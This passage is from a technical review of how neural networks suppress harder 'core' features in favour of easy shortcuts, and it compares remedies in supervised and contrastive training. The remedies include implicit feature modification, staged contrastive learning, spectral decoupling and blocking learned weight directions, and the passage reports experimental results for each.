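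| How often colour is right | Bits per image to correct it | Images needed before shape is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | 2,400 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 6,800 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 24,100 |
| 100% | 0 | Never |

The last row matches the case without counterexamples, in which shape never repays its cost.

To estimate $L$ for a real network, Marty and colleagues trained it on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative. They added up the extra loss on new examples before the network had learned the feature. A feature is simple in this sense if the network needs few examples to learn it, so $L$ depends on the network as well as the feature.

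They tested the predictions on coloured handwritten digits, using small fully connected networks trained to tell whether each digit was at least five. As the training set grew, the networks switched from using colour to using shape at close to the predicted size. Across many settings of reliability and complexity, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory covers only rules that use one kind of feature at a time.

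More data doesn't always make networks rely more on the core feature. In a second experiment, Marty and colleagues made the digit's shape indicate the wrong label 15% of the time. They also added one of 100 watermark patterns to the edge of each image. The watermark showed how to translate the colour into the correct label. As the training set grew, the networks first relied more on shape, then switched to the watermark once there was enough data to learn the patterns. These tests measured which features the networks used, so a probe might still have found shape after the switch.

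The formula also helps explain the results on bit strings. When the easy feature is right 80% of the time, adding the XOR feature saves about 0.36 bits per example, or 92 bits over 256 examples. An ideal compressor would learn the XOR, because it needs only about 9 bits to specify which two of the 32 bits to compare. Hermann and Lampinen's networks usually relied on the easy feature instead, which makes sense if gradient descent needs many more examples to find the right pair than an ideal code needs bits to specify it. This account also fits Paren's networks, which used the more predictive of two parities once they had enough data.

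Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn because the network has already learned part of them. They didn't test this, but it is consistent with a result from Kirichenko and colleagues, who fine-tuned pretrained networks on data without the groups that contain counterexamples, then fitted a new last layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. So a core feature can be decodable from a pretrained network even if the network saw no counterexamples during the biased fine-tuning.

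### Enough time, and the order of learning

Qiu and colleagues studied the speed of learning with unlimited fresh data, which separates the effect of training time from that of dataset size. They trained networks with 100 hidden units on strings of bits in which the core feature always determined the label. The simpler or more reliable the shortcut, the more slowly the networks learned the core feature. The delay was small until the shortcut's correlation with the label passed a threshold, then grew sharply. Even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning. But when 1% of examples contradicted the shortcut, the networks still learned the core feature perfectly eventually.

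For parities, Qiu and colleagues calculated which feature has the stronger gradient at the start. With $n$ bits in the input, a shortcut of $s$ bits and a core feature of $c$ bits, the ratio of the shortcut's gradient to the core feature's is roughly

$$(1-2q)\,n^{(c-s)/2}$$

With 25 input bits, the core feature's initial gradient becomes about 25 times weaker relative to the shortcut's for every two bits by which the core feature is longer. Counterexamples reduce the shortcut's advantage only through the first factor, which is still 0.8 when they make up 10% of the data.

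The same factor appears in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), which analyses very wide networks in the NTK regime. In this regime, the network learns the shortcut first if the shortcut's strength times $1-2q$ exceeds the core feature's strength. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time must therefore be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature, and one that is right 75% of the time must be more than twice as strong.

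A network that learns one feature first doesn't always finish learning it before starting on the other. It did when Qiu and colleagues paired a 4-bit parity as the shortcut with a 10-bit parity as the core feature. The network learned the shortcut completely before it made visible progress on the core feature. Knowing only some of a parity's bits doesn't help predict the answer, even if only one of the ten is missing.

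They also tested *staircase* functions, which depend on the sign of a sum such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots$. Each term adds one bit to the previous term, so learning the short terms makes the longer ones easier to learn. With a 7-bit staircase as the shortcut and a 14-bit one as the core feature, the network learned parts of both at once. Qiu and colleagues think real images are more like staircases, because simple visual patterns help a network learn complex ones. If so, an early-stopped network's mistakes may not identify the counterexamples. On the staircases and on a harder version of Dominoes, the overlap between these mistakes and the true counterexamples stayed below one half.

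To learn every feature, a network must keep the shortcut after it learns the core feature. In these experiments, separate groups of hidden units learned the two features. The shortcut's units kept their weights after the network learned the core feature if the shortcut was highly reliable, but when the shortcut was right only about 60% of the time, it became less decodable as the network came to rely on the core feature.

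A simplified model from the same work explains the difference. In it, each feature adds a fixed amount to the margin when it is right, and the shortcut subtracts its amount when it is wrong. With 10% counterexamples, the shortcut's best contribution is 2.2 before the network learns the core feature and still about 1.1 when the core feature's contribution is large. With 40% counterexamples, it falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A network therefore keeps both features only if the shortcut is right often enough to remain useful but wrong often enough for the core feature to matter.

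The learning rate may change this balance. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that, on coloured digits at a high learning rate, units that responded mainly to the class tended to keep doing so, while units that responded mainly to the shortcut did not. Large updates repeatedly reduced the network's reliance on the shortcut. Misclassified counterexamples to the shortcut plausibly cause these updates, but the evidence for this is indirect.

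### The conditions compared

Some of these conditions concern whether a network represents the core feature, and others concern whether it uses that feature. Results marked "Proved" have been proved only for the simplified setting named in the last column.

| Condition | Status | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| The shortcut is sometimes wrong | Shown in experiments | In Dominoes, 1% counterexamples were enough for a probe to read even the vehicles well |
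| The share of counterexamples does not shrink too fast as inputs grow | Necessity proved for a limited training period; sufficiency conjectured | LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, with simulations for fixed shares |
| If the shortcut is always right, the core feature is not much harder | Shown in experiments | The probe read second digits but largely failed on vehicles; for garments it did no better than the baseline |
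| The core feature is less noisy than the shortcut | Proved | Two-layer linear networks with squared error and unlimited data; the threshold was less exact in pretrained ResNets |
| There is enough data to repay the cost of the harder feature | Shown in experiments | Small networks and coloured digits, measured by use; that networks in general behave like optimal compressors is conjectured |
| Training lasts long enough | Shown in experiments | Qiu and colleagues' networks learned the core feature with 1% counterexamples; they proved the slowdown factor only for a network that has already learned the shortcut |
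| The shortcut stays useful after the network learns the core feature | Shown in experiments | Bit strings; matters only if the network is to keep both features |
| Pretraining has already taught part of the core feature | Shown in experiments | Waterbirds and CelebA without the groups that contain counterexamples; the compression explanation is conjectured |
| The learning rate is high enough to disrupt reliance on the shortcut | Conjectured | Coloured digits; may weaken the shortcut instead of preserving both features |

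## What restores suppressed features under each kind of training

Many of these conditions depend on the data, which researchers can't always change. Researchers have also tried to recover suppressed features by changing the training itself, and the results help test the explanations for suppression. If a network suppresses shape because colour already brings the loss close to its minimum, a change to the training should work only if it makes colour insufficient or rewards representing shape in some other way.

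### Destroying the shortcut

The most direct remedy in contrastive training is to change the easy feature at random in each view, so that it no longer identifies the matching view. Colour distortion does this to colour. Li and colleagues, whose images of digits on photographs had defeated SimCLR, also measured how much ImageNet accuracy depends on it:

| Training | All augmentations | Without colour distortion |
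|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| MoCo, another contrastive method | 71.1% | 60.4% |
| Filling in hidden parts of the image | 43.7% | 43.5% |

The third network lost almost no accuracy, so less varied training images alone don't explain the drops in the other two. The contrastive networks lost accuracy because colour helped them match views.

This remedy requires knowing which feature to destroy, and the network then can't learn that feature for other tasks. In Li and colleagues' digit images, one task is to name the digit and another is to name the background, so destroying either would keep the network from learning a feature that one of the tasks needs.

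### Harder comparisons

Another remedy is to make images harder to tell apart, by lowering the temperature or using harder negatives. In Robinson and colleagues' Trifeature experiments, networks trained this way represented shape and texture better but colour worse.

Their theorem about negatives that all share a colour, which holds for any shared feature, explains this trade-off. The negatives that an encoder represents as most similar to an image tend to share the features it already uses. Concentrating training on these negatives pushes the encoder towards new features but makes the old ones useless for telling the images apart.

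The trade doesn't appear on every dataset, however. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, trained SimCLR at three temperatures on Trifeature and on celebrity photographs selected so that three attributes were independent. Linear probes read the features with these accuracies:

| Feature | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.25$ | $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 66% | 81% | 44% |
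| Texture | 91% | 99% | 92% |
| Colour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Black hair | 84% | 58% | 57% |
| Smiling | 75% | 63% | 63% |
| Gender | 94% | 72% | 71% |

On the face images, the lowest temperature was best for all three attributes. On Trifeature, colour was not suppressed at any temperature, while shape and texture did best at the middle one. The best temperature therefore depends on the data, and finding it requires labels for the features one hopes to recover.

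### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues designed *implicit feature modification* to avoid the trade. Let $v$ be the embedding of a view, $v^+$ that of its positive and $v_i^-$ those of its negatives, all of length 1. The method shifts the positive and the negatives by a distance $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss most. For the positive that direction is straight away from $v$, and for the negatives it is straight towards $v$. The shift lowers the positive's similarity by $\varepsilon$ and raises each negative's by the same amount:

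$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log\frac{\exp((v\cdot v^+-\varepsilon)/\tau)}{\exp((v\cdot v^+-\varepsilon)/\tau)+\sum_i\exp((v\cdot v_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau)}$$

The encoder minimizes the average of this loss and the ordinary one, so it is still trained to keep the features it already uses.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\exp(-\varepsilon/\tau)$ turns the altered loss into the ordinary one with every negative counted $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this factor is 1.5 at a temperature of 0.5 and 55 at 0.05. In the RandBit calculation, each extra bit halves the number of negatives that share a view's code, so even a factor of 55 offsets fewer than six bits. The method should therefore help against a shortcut with few values, such as Trifeature's ten colours, but not against one that nearly identifies each image.

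The experiments fit this prediction. On Trifeature, Robinson and colleagues' method, implicit feature modification, improved the decodability of colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures they tried. Zhang and colleagues also found that it raised shape accuracy from 81% to 99% without harming texture or colour. They then tested it on CIFAR-MNIST, which adds a randomly chosen MNIST image to each CIFAR-10 photograph as a fourth channel, so almost every photograph has its own digit image. Probes for the ten photograph classes scored 29% with plain SimCLR and 11% with implicit feature modification, where chance is 10%.

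The gains are smaller when no shortcut has been deliberately added to the data. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the method raised MoCo's accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, it raised the share of variation in one breathing test that a linear model could explain from 57% to 62%, but some of the other medical measures did not improve significantly. Neither result shows which features the original networks had missed.

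### More outputs

Xue and colleagues' theorem about encoders with too few outputs suggests a simpler remedy, a larger embedding. They tested this on CIFAR-10 images with two random bits added, using ResNet-18 networks of different widths. They report a "class" and a "subclass" accuracy. The lower one must be for the ten original classes and the higher one for telling vehicles from animals, because 34.38% accuracy would be worse than guessing between two groups.

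| Width | Outputs | Ten classes | Vehicle or animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 34.38% | 86.73% |
| 64 | 512 | 71.96% | 96.82% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 76.69% | 97.65% |
| 4, with only the last block 16 times wider | 512 | 58.12% | 94.09% |

The first three rows don't isolate the number of outputs, because a wider network has more capacity in every layer. The last row comes closer, because only the last block is widened. Widening that block to 512 outputs gives 63% of the improvement on ten classes that comes from widening the whole network to 512 outputs. But larger networks usually classify better anyway, and the comparison doesn't include networks of the same widths trained without the bits.

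Adding outputs to the network doesn't help when the shortcut can identify almost every image. Xue and colleagues still saw suppression with larger embeddings on MNIST with 15 random bits. Li and colleagues doubled SimCLR's outputs from 512 to 1,024 on their digit images, and digit accuracy went from 16.0% to 15.8%. Xue and colleagues' other theorem on suppression predicts this result when the augmentations leave the shortcut intact.

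Li and colleagues offer a different explanation. Suppose an encoder with few outputs has the lowest loss possible for its size. Adding outputs that are always zero changes neither the loss nor the information in the representation, and the gradient is still zero. Beyond about 200 outputs, the best possible loss hardly improves, so leaving such a point would lower the loss very little. But the proof doesn't establish that training gets stuck, because the point may be a saddle, where the loss still decreases in some directions.

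### Predicting the input

Li and colleagues' own remedy gives the encoder a reason to keep what the contrastive loss lets it discard. They hide patches of each image and train a decoder to fill them in from the encoder's output. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + 10\,L_{\text{prediction}}$$

where the second term is the squared error of the reconstructed pixels. Training starts with prediction alone and then adds the contrastive loss. Afterwards they discard the decoder. These are the accuracies of classifiers on the frozen encoders, for the digit images and for photographs of faces:

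| Feature | MoCo | MoCo with input prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 15.7% | 88.3% |
| Background object | 48.5% | 46.5% |
| Age | 44.5% | 50.0% |
| Gender | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Ethnicity | 61.9% | 61.2% |

The encoder represents the digits again, and performance on the background drops by two points. The encoder evidently had the capacity for both features, but the contrastive loss had provided too little training signal for the digit. Li and colleagues also didn't have to specify which feature was missing.

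With prediction, however, the encoder could still neglect a small or faint feature, because it adds little to the squared error. A digit covers many pixels, so leaving it out makes the reconstruction visibly wrong. On ordinary ImageNet training with every augmentation, adding prediction made almost no difference (71.0% against 71.1%). Without colour distortion, it helped (65.9% against MoCo's 60.4%).

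### A contrastive loss that adds up features

Wu and colleagues replaced the InfoNCE loss instead of adding to it. Their *Fisher contrastive learning* computes two covariance matrices for each batch. $\Sigma_W$ measures how much the two views of an image differ, and $\Sigma_B$ measures how much the images differ from one another. The loss is

$$L = -\log \mathrm{tr}\left((\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma_B\right)$$

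where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse well defined. If the features are uncorrelated and $\lambda$ is negligible, the trace is a sum of ratios, one per feature, of variance between images to variance between views. Suppose colour has a ratio of 8 and shape a ratio of 2. An encoder that represents both scores 10, while one that fills two outputs with colour scores only 8. Shape thus improves the score even if colour already identifies every image.

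The features still compete somewhat. The logarithm divides the gradient for shape by the total score, so a strong colour feature slows the learning of shape. A feature that the augmentations leave unchanged has no variance between views, so its ratio could be far larger than all the others. RandBit would therefore be a demanding test of this method, but Wu and colleagues used an easier one. Their artificial data had two informative coordinates and sixteen of pure noise, and the augmentations disturbed all eighteen slightly. In a single run, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 85.3% on the new method's representation and 58.0% on SimCLR's.

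For the leukaemia application, Wu and colleagues pretrained encoders on images of white blood cells, fine-tuned them on 82 patients and tested them on 24 others, half of whom had the rare subtype. The new method diagnosed 75.0% correctly and SimCLR 66.7%, a difference of two patients. VICReg, an earlier method without negatives, got 70.8%, one patient fewer than the new method. They report no margins of error and didn't identify a feature that SimCLR had suppressed in the cells, so the result is compatible with less suppression but is very weak evidence for it.

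### Learning in stages

Zhang and colleagues accept that a single encoder may trade one feature for another, and they keep several encoders. Their *multistage contrastive learning* works as follows:

1. Train an encoder in the ordinary way.
2. Sort the images into clusters by their representations. If the encoder relies on colour, images of one colour tend to share a cluster.
3. Train a new encoder, comparing each image only with negatives from its own cluster.
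4. Repeat, using only negatives that have shared a cluster with the image at every earlier stage.
5. Join the outputs of all the encoders into one long representation.

This makes use of Robinson and colleagues' theorem. Within a cluster, the old feature doesn't help tell examples apart, so the new encoder has to learn another, while the first encoder preserves the old one. With three stages, accuracy on the photographs in CIFAR-MNIST rose from 29% to 87%, and accuracy on the digits stayed at about 99%. Shape accuracy on Trifeature rose from 81% to 100%.

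The final representation uses three encoders and 600 epochs of training, compared with one encoder and 200 epochs for SimCLR, so some of the gain might come from the extra encoders and training alone. A longer experiment makes that unlikely. Zhang and colleagues ran seven stages with only two clusters each and probed every encoder separately. Up to the fourth stage, the encoders represented the digits but not the photographs. At the fifth, they abruptly switched to representing the photographs, and digit accuracy fell, as one would expect if the digits stopped distinguishing images only after enough rounds of clustering.

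They also applied the method to CLIP in 2024 and tested it on pairs of images that CLIP encodes similarly despite their different content, such as rabbits facing left and right. Three further stages of training raised the average score from 20.0% to 32.6%, but the orientation score fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. The scores move in steps of 6.7 points, which suggests only fifteen items per category. The comparison also lacks a CLIP model given the same extra training with ordinary negatives.

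### Penalising confident answers

On the supervised side, *Gradient Starvation* proposes *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs. With two classes and a margin $m_i$ on example $i$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i \left[\log(1+e^{-m_i}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,m_i^2\right]$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss on one example is lowest at a margin of about 1.6, or a probability of 84%, so the network gains nothing by using the shortcut to become more confident than that. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that, in the linearised regime, the penalty removes the coupling through which one feature suppresses another. The penalty also restored the curved boundary between their two groups of points.

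"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" tested spectral decoupling on coloured digits divided into two classes. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test set. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network using only shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling and 73.0% with ordinary training on greyscale images.

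The network still used colour. On coloured images without a digit, it predicted the label associated with the colour as often as the ordinary network did, but with less confidence, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present. However, Pezeshki and colleagues used the test images to choose the strength of the penalty. They had little alternative, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so nothing in the training data favours shape.

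On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This experiment used a variant of the penalty that pulls the outputs towards a target value, with the target and penalty strength set separately for each class. These per-class settings can also correct for the rarity of blond hair. Last-layer retraining does at least as well on this dataset without changing the features, so the penalty may improve how the network weights hair colour rather than how well it represents it, which only a probe could determine.

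The penalty can help only if the training data includes counterexamples, on which the shortcut and the suppressed feature disagree. In the earlier example with colour inputs of ±5 and shape inputs of ±1, the shortcut is always right, and colour supplies 25 times as much of the margin as shape. The penalty stops the total margin at 1.6 but leaves that ratio unchanged.

### Blocking what the network has learned

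*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) addresses the case without counterexamples, using Shah and colleagues' images, each of which joins a digit to a vehicle. Yunis assumes that a network's most important features lie along the strongest directions of its weight matrices, which a singular value decomposition identifies. After training a small fully connected network, Yunis records the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix, resets the weights and trains again. During the new run, the procedure removes any component along the recorded directions from the weights and their updates. Each further round adds three more directions for each matrix.

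Yunis tested which half of the image a network used by replacing the digit or vehicle with one from the other class. In the first round, swapping the digits produced nearly 100% error, and swapping the vehicles made no difference. In late rounds, swapping the vehicles produced error rates of 60% or more, and swapping the digits produced error rates below 50%. The networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly but made more mistakes on new images.

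A supervised network can therefore base its answers on vehicles even when every training image has a perfectly predictive digit, provided that something blocks the digit. Switching the optimiser to Muon, which gives weaker directions relatively larger updates, was not enough to make networks use the vehicles. A version of the method that treated all the weights as one long list, rather than as matrices, also failed to do so.

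The evidence about representation is weaker. A linear probe on the middle layers distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy in five early networks and 69.3% (± 3.9 points) in five late ones. Shah and colleagues had reached 68.9% with a linear classifier on the raw photographs, so the late networks seem to have preserved what was already easy to read from the pixels without learning much more about vehicles.

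Nor did the method carry over to larger tasks. Yunis trained sets of ten ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet pictures and used linear probes to classify CIFAR-100:

| Networks | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ten, trained independently | 29.8% |
| Ten, each avoiding earlier directions | 30.4% |
| Ten, each penalised for resembling an earlier one | 35.7% |

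Blocking directions was no better than starting from different random weights, within the margin of error. Yunis suggests that a network can encode the same information along new directions, for example by rearranging its units. The penalty in the last row avoids this problem because it compares how two networks arrange the same batch of images, regardless of unit order. The penalty improves accuracy, but these images have no known shortcut, so the gain shows more varied features and not necessarily the return of a suppressed one.

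Even this penalty failed for language models. Yunis trained small models on children's stories and tested them on a simplified Wikipedia. No version of the penalty beat an ensemble of independently trained models, nor did several methods that acted on the models' predictions or mistakes. The penalty made the models' internal representations less alike, but their training signals stayed similar, which suggests that the models satisfied the penalty without learning to predict differently.

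### The two sides compared

| Remedy | Training | Must one know the shortcut? | Effect on the easy feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying it by augmentation | Both | Yes | Lost on purpose |
| Lower temperature, harder negatives | Contrastive | No, but choosing the setting takes labels for the wanted feature | Worse in some experiments |
| Implicit feature modification | Contrastive | No | Kept on Trifeature |
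| More outputs | Contrastive | No | Kept |
| Input prediction | Contrastive | No | Slightly worse |
| Fisher contrastive learning | Contrastive | No | Not measured |
| Learning in stages | Contrastive | No | Later encoders may lose it; the first keeps it |
| Spectral decoupling | Supervised | No, but tuning used data where the shortcut fails | Kept, with less influence |
| Blocking learned directions | Supervised | No | Later networks use it less; the first keeps it |

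Implicit feature modification makes the network separate images by a wider margin, while spectral decoupling discourages wide margins. The difference probably comes from the scale of the outputs. Contrastive embeddings have a fixed length, so an encoder that reads only colour can't separate two red images however long it trains, and a stricter loss rewards learning other features. A supervised classifier's scores can grow without limit, so the network can meet a stricter requirement by enlarging its weights on colour. Spectral decoupling helps by removing the reward for doing this.

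Learning in stages and blocking learned directions, by contrast, both let one network learn the easy feature, then make that feature unusable and train another network. Both methods recovered the neglected half of a joined image, which suggests that learning the easy feature first contributes to suppression in both supervised and contrastive training.

Few remedies have reported results under both supervised and contrastive training. Colour distortion improved SimCLR on ImageNet but slightly harmed supervised networks, for which colour may have been a useful clue to the class. Yunis cites earlier work in which joining independently trained networks improved transfer after both supervised and self-supervised training. But Shah and colleagues' ensembles still used only the simplest feature, so joining networks helps only with features that some of them learn. Yunis's procedure acts on weights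 and needs no labels, so one could apply it unchanged to SimCLR on RandBit or CIFAR-MNIST, but the thesis doesn't include that experiment.
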